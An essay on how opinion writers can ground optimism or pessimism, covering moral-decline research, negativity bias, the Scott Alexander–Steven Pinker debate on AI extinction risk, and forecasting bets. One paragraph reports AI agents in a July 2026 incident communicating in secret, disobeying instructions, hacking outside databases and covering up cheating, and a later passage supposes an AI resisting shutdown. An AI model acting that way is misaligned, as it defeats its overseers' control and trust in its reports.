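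Talking to others may make people more optimistic or more pessimistic. *The Social Transmission of Optimism* (Bel-Álvarez, Garcia-Arch and Fuentemilla, 2026) found that 179 participants became more optimistic after imagining the future together. But Peña and Rajaram mention an unpublished study in which working with a partner made people more negative about their country's future.

### The belief that people used to be better

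People extrapolate from their beliefs about the past, so someone who wrongly thinks that people have been getting crueller for fifty years has a reason to fear the next fifty. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) compiled answers from 220,772 Americans to 177 survey questions, asked between 1949 and 2019, about whether morality had changed. On 84% of the questions, most people said it had declined. The share who said so did not change over those seventy years. Surveys of 354,120 people in 59 other countries gave much the same result.

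To find out whether morality had really declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert used surveys that asked people about the present, such as whether someone had treated them with respect the day before. They found 107 such questions, which pollsters had repeated over at least ten years and put to about 4.5 million Americans. The answers hardly changed over time, and the year of the survey explained, on average, less than 0.3% of the variation in them.

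They think two ordinary habits of mind could produce the illusion. People notice bad behaviour more than good, and the news reports plenty of it. Bad memories also tend to fade faster than good ones, or at least become less upsetting. Suppose a woman hears about 40 kind acts and 60 cruel ones every year. Twenty years later, she remembers 30 of the first year's kind acts but only 15 of its cruel ones. The present looks 40% kind to her and the past 67% kind, although the proportion hasn't changed.

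If this explanation is right, people should see less decline among those they know well, about whom they hear mostly good things. In an experiment with 283 Americans, participants said that people in general had become less kind and honest since 2005, but that the people they knew personally had improved. People should also see little decline before they were born, because they have no memories of that time. A second experiment tested this with 387 people, and Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) repeated it with 533. Participants rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at several dates, on a seven-point scale.

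| Change in the average rating | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| From 40 to 20 years before the participant's birth | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| From 20 years before birth to birth | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| From birth to age 20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| From age 20 to the present | −0.68 | −0.73 |

The replication is close and shows that people reliably report a decline that begins around their own birth. Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that it doesn't show that selective attention and memory cause the belief. *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* suggests a different fault of memory, in which people project their own traits onto the children of the past. For example, well-read adults overestimate how much children used to read.

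The sharpest criticism is that the decline may be real. In Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Scott Alexander points out that most of the questions about current behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015, which is not what people mean by the good old days. One question, whether people are afraid to walk alone near home at night, goes back to the 1960s. The share who said yes barely changed, from 34% to 37%, while the rate of violent crime rose about two and a half times. Alexander suggests that fear stayed the same because many people moved to safer suburbs.

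He also doubts the claim that the survey year explained almost none of the variation in answers. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% over fifty years, yet the year explains only 0.8% of the variation. This is because people interviewed in the same year disagree so much that even a large change in the average explains little of the total. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, the year would explain 0.3% of the variation if answers shifted steadily by about nine percentage points. Mastroianni and Gilbert's measure could therefore miss changes that most people would consider important.

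Alexander's own explanation is that each generation judges the present by the standards it grew up with. An American born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church, working hard and avoiding sex before marriage. By those standards morality has declined, so she can say so without misremembering the past. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, supports his assumption that standards change.

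His explanation fits surveys that ask about "moral values" well, but it fits the experiments less well, since they asked about kindness and honesty. He took the slightly lower ratings for forty years before birth as a sign that people think morality peaked around their birth. In the replication, that difference was too small to matter.

The best evidence of an illusion of moral decline comes from experiments using the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Cooperation in these experiments rose between 1956 and 2017, but most people Mastroianni and Gilbert asked believed it had fallen. Those people were clearly wrong, though behaviour in a laboratory game is only a small part of morality.

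### Whether gloom pays

Even a writer with no bias might learn to sound gloomy if readers reward it. Upworthy, a website known for emotional headlines, tested its headlines by randomly showing readers different ones for the same story. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these trials, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

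The average headline got only about 1,390 clicks for every 100,000 times it appeared, so one more negative word would add about 32 clicks. Other differences in wording can matter far more. In one trial, two headlines for the same story each contained a word that counts as negative, but the one with "crushed" got a click rate of 1.10% and the one with "troubling" got 0.66%.

Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, but words associated with fear lowered it, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The result for anger was inconclusive. The fear result weakens the usual inference from the study to forecasts of doom, because warnings about the end of civilisation seem more likely to use the language of fear than of sadness. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may prompt people to share articles more than to click on them. *Negative online news articles are shared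 more to social media* (2024) does find that people share negative news more.

Matias (2024), who had helped publish Upworthy's archive, later reported that 22% of the headline tests might not have assigned headlines to readers at random, probably because of a problem with stored copies of web pages. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. Another team's study of the archive, *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, also found that negative emotion words attracted clicks, and its results held up under the same check. But both studies use data from one unusual website between 2013 and 2015, so they aren't independent replications.

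Gloom may also make a writer seem clever. Amabile (1983), in *Brilliant but Cruel*, had people read positive and negative excerpts from book reviews, including versions she had edited to change the verdict but not the content. Readers thought the negative reviewers were more intelligent, competent and expert than the positive ones, even when independent judges considered the positive review better written. According to The Dish (2014), quoting the journalist Clive Thompson, Amabile showed 55 students excerpts by a single *New York Times* reviewer without naming the reviewer.

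Later research found the opposite for online reviews by ordinary customers. Kim and Goodman (2023) ran twelve studies for *Are Critics More Credible?*, and in all but one, participants found the negative reviewers less credible. For example, 347 students rated a reviewer's credibility at 3.60 on average when the reviewer had given a blender one star, and at 4.31 when the reviewer had given it five.

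Kim and Goodman think the difference arises because people expect customers to be positive and distrust those who aren't. When they chose subjects that people expect to dislike, such as public parking, negative reviewers were rated about as credible as positive ones (4.21 against 4.24). Their work doesn't replicate Amabile's experiment, because it measured how credible reviewers seemed rather than how intelligent, and readers may expect professional critics, unlike customers, to be harsh. If expectations matter in forecasting too, a warning of collapse might damage a writer's credibility during a boom but not during a recession.

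Positive people also tend to be better liked. Amabile's readers found the negative reviewers less likeable, and Scientific American describes a study in which classmates thought better of people who rated others positively. None of these experiments tested extravagant optimism about technology, which may bring other rewards. A company seeking investors gains more from promising a cure for cancer than from predicting disappointment. Tetlock attributes the poor record of famous experts to broadcasters' preference for confident people with a simple story. That preference would help people who predict abundance as much as those who predict doom.

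### Why a biased belief may still be true

A bias can explain why someone holds a belief without showing that the belief is false. People who notice cruelty and forget it quickly would think morality was declining whether or not it was. To show that they are mistaken, researchers have to measure morality itself, which is why so much of Alexander's dispute with Mastroianni and Gilbert concerns the survey data. Nobody can make the equivalent measurement for the world of 2100. None of these experiments scored forecasts of civilisation's distant future, and participants mostly wrote lists or gave ratings, not probabilities.

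The same applies to motives. An executive who predicts abundance to help sell shares could still be right, as could a columnist who predicts collapse to attract readers. Their motives are a reason to give their opinions less weight and to check their evidence more carefully, but not to believe the opposite.

A known bias can make some statements more informative. Suppose a gloomy columnist predicts decline in 90% of the cases where decline follows, but also in 70% of the cases where it doesn't. A reader who starts out thinking decline has a 50% chance should raise her estimate only to about 56% after a gloomy column. If the columnist instead predicts no decline, the reader should lower her estimate from 50% to 25%.

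## How opinion writers can ground their optimism or pessimism

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about whether AI might wipe out humanity, with a bet on the audience's vote. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He had once been on the winning side of a debate about whether humanity's best days lie ahead, and he said it edified nobody. He added that people who believe in bets should bet on predictions that anyone can verify, not on who persuades a crowd.

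The two have since argued by open letter. Some of their claims are ones that events could prove wrong, and others are not.

### What Alexander and Pinker disagree about

Pinker thinks that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single scale, running from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

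Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. His main argument is that GPT-6 is more capable than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he sees no good reason to think that progress will stop just short of human ability. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a typical test. He also mentions a 2017 joke paper "proving" that machines can never be larger than humans, since a snake is longer than a person but not as tall. The proof fails because "large" is vague but still allows clear comparisons, such as between a cruise ship and a man.

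Alexander also points to Pinker's record, saying that Pinker had doubted since 2019 that AI would get much better. In 2022 they took part in a long email argument about GPT-3, which couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Aaronson recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders and Alexander's by its abilities. A year later Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and an unreleased OpenAI model has now solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in fluid mathematics. Pinker has admitted that he underestimated language models, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

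Alexander has clearly won the part of the argument about how capable AI will become. But Pinker's more important claim is that stories of AI doom confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, and rising test scores have almost no bearing on that. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament on human extinction, forecasters who were right about the near term did not have noticeably different views about 2100 from other forecasters.

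Pinker's point about experiments also holds, though in a weaker form. An AI that has to wait for experiments might still overtake every human scientist, but more slowly, which would give people more time to notice if something was going wrong.

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write. In that ending, AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, then exterminates humanity in mid-2030. Pinker complains that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three without giving a date. He adds that 2027, the scenario's most likely year, was then about six weeks away, but that date was for the arrival of extremely capable AI, not the end of the world.

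The complaint about dates is fair for extinction itself, but Alexander has dated some of the steps that would lead to it. On Astral Codex Ten he defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that tried to eliminate them. He gives a 50% chance that this comes within ten years of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 25% chance within three years. His median date for such AI is 2034, so his median for the point of no return is very roughly the mid-2040s. He calls the estimate "hand-wavey".

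| Claim | Kind | Horizon | When anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander: each GPT generation will be better than the last | Trend | Near | At each release |
| Alexander: 50% chance by 2034 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Trend | Near and medium | By 2034, along with his other forecasts |
| Alexander: 50% chance that the point of no return comes within ten years of that | Mechanism | Medium | Perhaps only once it is too late |
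| Alexander: about a 20% chance that AI causes extinction | Mechanism | None given | Never, if it happens |
| Pinker: past predictions of doomsday have all failed | Track record | Past | Now, but only because people survived |
| Pinker: intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate | Mechanism | All | Partly now, from how AI agents behave |
| Pinker: bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents are real dangers | Mechanism | Near | Within a few years, if he gave probabilities |
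| Pinker: talk of doom does not help people deal with those dangers | Cause and effect | Near | Now, if someone ran the studies |

Values seem to explain little of the dispute, since both men want humanity to survive and want work on safety. But Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, while Pinker wants careful engineering, independent oversight and legal liability. This policy difference is partly about facts and partly about how much progress each would give up for a given reduction in risk. No future event can settle the second part.

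Alexander and Pinker could already bet on the speed of change. Alexander's forecasts of when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and how quickly it will then spread imply at least a 6% chance (25% × 25%) that AI does half of all knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2030, if the two are independent. If Pinker thinks the chance is 1%, and Alexander stakes $10 against Pinker's $300, then by their own estimates Alexander expects to gain about $9 and Pinker about $7, so both should accept.

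A bet about whether AI systems will seek power would be harder to write, because people can disagree about whether an event counts as power-seeking. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents communicated in secret, disobeyed their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts all this but finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. To make such a bet, Pinker and Alexander would have to agree before the next incident on what counts as an AI seeking power.

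### Beliefs that suit the believer

In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options from a buffet*, Masley (2026) explains why he finds some views attractive. He is cheerful by temperament, likes markets and technology, and is drawn to the idea that AI will make the world very strange without endangering anyone's survival. When he walks past his local bookshop in Washington, the danger seems abstract by comparison. He realised that he was choosing beliefs according to what holding them would suggest about him. He thinks the same impulse would have led him to play down the risk of both world wars before they happened.

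He was a teacher when Covid-19 reached the United States. About a week and a half before his school closed, while most of his colleagues were still laughing at the idea that it might, he told his students to take their belongings home every day. The virus was spreading very fast and the reported death rate was high, so he expected schools to close if the trend continued. Yet when someone sent the school an anonymous threat of a shooting, he went to work as usual, because such threats are nearly always false and he thought the drive there was more dangerous. He also talked students out of believing that climate change would destroy society within a few years.

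Masley was alarmed once and calm twice, each time after looking at a trend or a base rate. That is much better evidence of good judgement than a reputation for being hopeful or gloomy. But he chose the examples himself, and the spread of a virus whose cases are doubling every few days is easy to extrapolate. The danger Alexander describes depends on AI doing something it has not yet done on a large scale, so Masley can use his method to estimate when AI will be very capable, but not to predict how it will then behave.

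Friends and acquaintances can shape a writer's outlook as much as temperament does. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania writes that he happened to know two of the cleverest critics of AI doom, Pinker and Robin Hanson, before he began investigating the subject, and that talking to them shifted his views "quite a bit". The shift may have been in the right direction, but a writer with friends at an AI safety organisation might have moved the other way after equally good conversations. Writers can guard against this by seeking out the best advocate of the opposing view before they publish.

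Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are often told that they are simply pessimists. In *Are you just pessimistic?* they reply that they are more hopeful than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and human nature, and less worried about nuclear war and climate change. If so, their warning about AI could still be wrong, but it is more informative than the same warning from someone who predicts disaster about everything.

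Yudkowsky and Soares also object to readers settling on a probability in the middle after hearing some hopeful stories and some frightening ones. Anyone could write hundreds of stories in which the world has exactly eight whales two centuries from now, all of them purple. The stories wouldn't make this likely, because an outcome that specific won't happen unless something powerful is aiming at it. They think a good future with superintelligent AI is just as specific.

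Yudkowsky and Soares are right that counting stories is useless. But powerful people are aiming at a good future with AI, unlike the purple whales, so the argument also depends on the claim that developers have very little control over what their systems will aim at. Yudkowsky and Soares add that most possible aims are bad. That would matter only if the aims were about equally likely, and Alexander's example of the aliens shows what is wrong with that assumption. Researchers can test how much control developers have over today's systems, and a writer who accepts or rejects the book's conclusion should be able to say what those tests have found.

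### Writers who let others check them

Writers can publish probabilities with their predictions and grade them later. Alexander did this for several years on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He listed predictions for the coming year, then counted how many had come true at each level of confidence.

One year of forecasts reveals little about a columnist's calibration. Suppose she makes ten forecasts at 90% confidence. If she is perfectly calibrated, at least nine will come true about 74% of the time. But this will also happen about 15% of the time if only 70% of such forecasts come true. After five years and fifty forecasts, the two cases are much easier to tell apart, because she should have about 45 successes in the first and 35 in the second. She also has to choose the questions before she knows the answers, and ideally let someone else mark her forecasts, since Ray Kurzweil marked his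 own predictions far more generously than Dan Luu did.

When a writer bets on a forecast, an opponent checks the wording. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on the website Long Bets that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning no later than the end of 2020. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017. Long Now's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* gives the stake as $400, which the loser would pay to charity. The terms, which Bob Ostertag quotes on his blog, were fairly careful. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, and the count would be the highest figure from three named health authorities.

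Rees and Pinker argue opposite sides in their article *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees, 2021). Rees thought that many years of gradual gains could end in one sudden loss, and that biotechnology, unlike a nuclear weapon, needs only small and widely available equipment. Pinker answered that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a disease, and that any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely.

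Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties, but it would count towards the bet only if it began with a human act or error, such as a laboratory leak. Before the deadline, Matt Ridley expected that Rees would have to pay, although he thought this would be the wrong result. When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but he and Rees agreed to wait for better evidence. By June they wrote that they might never be able to settle the bet.

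The terms said how to count the victims, but the dispute turned out to be about the cause. Nor would settling it have shown whose outlook was better. Someone who asked in 2017 whether the next few years would be good for human health needed a forecast that covered natural pandemics, and the bet left them out. (The bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich on metal prices had a similar weakness.)

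Alexander found a way to bet on where Covid-19 came from without needing proof. He and his opponents agreed to settle the bet by checking whether two years of new evidence had persuaded superforecasters, most of whom thought the virus had a natural origin, to favour a laboratory leak. It hadn't, and in August 2026 he reported in *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000.

Alexander, who won the bet, admits that he was betting at least as much on human nature as on the virus's origin, because decisive evidence seldom appears four to six years after an event and people seldom change their minds without it. His win shows that he understood how opinion would change, but it adds little to the case for a natural origin.

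### Betting on the end of the world

Ordinary bets can't be used to measure the risk of human extinction. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2040, and someone offers her a thousand dollars for every dollar she stakes. She should refuse at any odds, because she would lose her stake if she were wrong and nobody would be alive to pay her if she were right. The odds on offer therefore can't be used to estimate the danger. A prediction market on extinction would have the same problem, and its price would tend to be too low.

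Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after it does, so the optimist can pay them in advance, while they can still use the money. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030.

These terms are a poor measure of how worried the two people are. Someone who valued money equally in 2017 and 2030 would gain from Yudkowsky's side of the deal only if the chance of doom were above 50%, but someone who was short of cash or impatient might accept with a much lower estimate. The terms amount to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Anyone who could borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better there, since neither loan would have to be repaid if the world ended. The lender also has to trust the borrower for thirteen years. Such a loan is still a good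 way for two people to show publicly that they mean what they say.

Early indicators are more useful for most writers. Two people who disagree about 2100 can look for an event that one of them thinks is much more likely than the other does by, for example, 2029, and bet on it. But the available indicators tend to be about the speed of progress. Even the worried experts and sceptics who spent months looking for good questions together found none that they expected to resolve much of their disagreement.

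Another method, usually called reciprocal scoring, pays forecasters for predicting what other careful forecasters will answer. The 2022 extinction tournament used a version of it. Suppose two groups study the same question without communicating, and each member earns money for guessing the other group's median forecast. Each member knows that the other group has the same evidence and the same reason to be careful, so her best guess will often be whatever she thinks the evidence supports. This gives her a reason to study the evidence even though nobody will ever learn the answer.

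The incentive fails if a forecaster thinks the others share a mistake. Someone who believes the risk is 20%, but expects everyone else to say 1%, will earn most by answering 1%, even if she is the only person who has noticed the danger. Organisers can reduce this problem by also asking for each person's own estimate, without payment, and publishing both. A large gap between the two would show that many forecasters disagreed with what they took to be the general opinion.

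### Rewriting a column

Most columnists will never arrange such a bet or tournament, but they can make their own claims easier to check. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a measure and say what you are comparing it with.
2. Make a separate claim for each horizon.
3. Start from a trend or a base rate.
4. Give the chance of crossing a transformative threshold by each date.
5. Give a range for what happens after the crossing.
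6. Say what would change your mind.
7. State your value judgement separately.

Suppose a columnist writes, "The next few years will be good ones. After that, AI will plunge us into dark decades, and nobody can say what lies on the other side."

"Good" could mean almost anything, so the writer chooses global life expectancy, which most readers care about and statisticians publish every year. She will compare the figures for 2031 and 2056 with the figure for 2026. If everyone has died by either date, she will count life expectancy as lower.

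Rees and Pinker report that average life expectancy rose by seven years in 25 years. At that rate, it would rise another 1.4 years by 2031 and more than eight by 2056. But it fell sharply during China's famine around 1960 and again during Covid-19. Two large interruptions in about fifteen five-year periods would suggest up to a 13% chance of a lower figure in 2031. Both falls were brief, however, and similar ones would affect the writer's forecast only if they came close to the final year. She gives a 92% chance of a rise by 2031 if AI has not transformed society. For 2056 she gives 97%, because a disaster would have to wipe out thirty years of gains to prevent a rise.

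She defines the threshold as AI doing half of today's knowledge-work jobs. Alexander's estimates put this at about the mid-2040s, with at least a 6% chance by the end of 2030. She has no better source, so she puts the chance of reaching the threshold at 10% by 2031 and 60% by 2056. She doesn't know what AI would do to life expectancy after that. It might cure cancer or help someone design a plague, so she puts the chance that life expectancy rises if the threshold is crossed at between 50% and 95%. She then weights the cases with and without the crossing by their probabilities, as in the earlier example of a forecast that mixes two futures. This gives an overall chance of a rise of 88% to 92% for 2031 and 69% to 96% for 2056.

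These figures don't support "dark decades". Even on her gloomiest assumptions, people will probably live longer in 2056 than they do today. She asks herself why she is still afraid and realises she was thinking of something less likely and much worse, so she adds a forecast for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

Nothing on that scale has happened in the past century, and she gives such an event a 2% chance over thirty years if AI doesn't transform society. If it does, she thinks the chance by 2056 could be anywhere from 2% to 25%. Weighting the two cases gives a total between 2% and 16%. For 2031 she gets less than 1%, since few of the dangers would have time to develop.

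| Columnist's forecast | By 2031 | By 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does half of today's knowledge-work jobs | 10% | 60% |
| Global life expectancy is higher than in 2026 | 88% to 92% | 69% to 96% |
| A catastrophe has killed a tenth of humanity | Under 1% | 2% to 16% |

Total risk always grows with the length of the period, so she compares the risk per year to check whether she expects the later decades to be more dangerous. In her most pessimistic case she does, because the risk rises from less than 0.2% a year up to 2031 to about 0.7% a year afterwards, but in her most optimistic case it never rises.

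About the world after 2056 she has no forecast, and she resists the temptation to make her ignorance sound ominous.

She then names evidence that would change her forecasts. If AI is doing less than a twentieth of knowledge-work jobs at the end of 2030, she will lower the 60% to 40%. If an AI system carries out a serious attack that nobody asked for, and keeps going after its developers try to stop it, she will discard the lower end of her range for catastrophe. She has to write this down now, because afterwards it will be easy to decide that the jobs were the wrong kind or that the attack wasn't serious.

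The writer's value judgement comes last. Rees and Pinker cite an estimate that the world loses 1.65 billion years of life to premature death every year, and another 853 million healthy years to illness and disability. If advanced AI would reduce these losses by a tenth, delaying it for ten years would lose about 2.5 billion years of healthy life. But if the delay also cut the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, it would save an expected 3.3 billion years, assuming the world's more than eight billion people have forty years left on average.

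The two totals are close, so small changes in the assumptions could reverse the result. They also count only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations will want the delay even if it reduces the risk by far less. Someone else may think it wrong to let identifiable people die of cancer to reduce the risk slightly. These two people can agree on every number in the columnist's table, so she should tell her readers which of them she sides with.

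Her new paragraph might read:

> I think there's about a 90% chance that people will be living longer in 2031 than they are now. By 2056, I expect AI to be doing at least half of today's office work. I can't tell how well that will go, but even my most pessimistic estimate leaves a two-in-three chance that people will be living longer than today. I'm frightened by the chance of a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of us or more. That chance could be 2% or 15%, and I would accept slower medical progress to reduce it.

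This version is less dramatic than "dark decades", and an editor may well prefer the original. But readers can disagree with specific parts of it, and in 2031 they can start checking who was right.

### False precision

Some people think such forecasts are better without numbers. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from apocalyptic claims about them, distrust "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They want readers to examine how a disaster could happen, and to check the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking figures. Pinker's interview with Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, discusses where such figures come from.

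These probabilities are often based on very little evidence. The columnist's 16% is 0.4 × 2% plus 0.6 × 25%, and she guessed the 25%. The arithmetic is exact, but the result is no more reliable than her guess, so she rounds it in print. A probability deserves the scorn it gets if it comes without a date or a pathway to the outcome.

A writer who leaves out numbers is still guessing, however. Calling doom scenarios "preposterous" is also an estimate, but readers can't tell whether it means one in fifty or one in a billion, and those odds would justify very different policies. Pinker himself observes that Alexander's odds of extinction are higher than a prediction market's odds that Marco Rubio will win the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison is an effective way to show readers how extreme Alexander's claim is, and Pinker could make it only because Alexander had given a number.

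How much precision a writer needs depends on the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even someone who can only say "maybe it's fifty-fifty" has more than enough reason to want an aggressive international response. At that level, an error of twenty points in either direction would hardly matter. The difference between 0.1% and 5% matters much more, because a ten-year delay might be justified at 5% but not at 0.1%. Estimates in that range are also the hardest to make. It is then more honest to give a wide range and say which policies would make sense at both ends.

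### Whether hope or fear is useful

Other writers defend their outlook by pointing to its effects. Optimists say hope gives people the energy to solve problems, and pessimists say fear makes them take precautions. Pinker criticises pessimists on the same grounds, arguing that predicting doom does nothing to help with the dangers he takes seriously.

According to IT之家, he cites as evidence that many of the people driving the race to release AI products came from the circles that had been warning about them. If fear of AI led people to found the companies now racing to build it, the warnings may have backfired. But this doesn't make the danger any smaller, because accurate warnings could have started the same race as false ones.

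People who claim that hope or fear is useful are also forecasting how readers will react, and they rarely test that forecast. The same warning might lead one reader to work on safety and another to give up. Masley's warning to his students was useful because the school did close. If he had predicted a closure every winter to encourage tidy habits, they would have had no reason to listen in 2020.

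A columnist can reasonably choose her subjects, and how much space to give remedies, based on the likely effects of her work. She can also urge people to prepare for a 5% risk as seriously as for a likely one if the loss would be large enough. But if she believes the risk is 5% and prints 30% to get people to act, readers who find out will discount her next warning, even if she hasn't exaggerated it.
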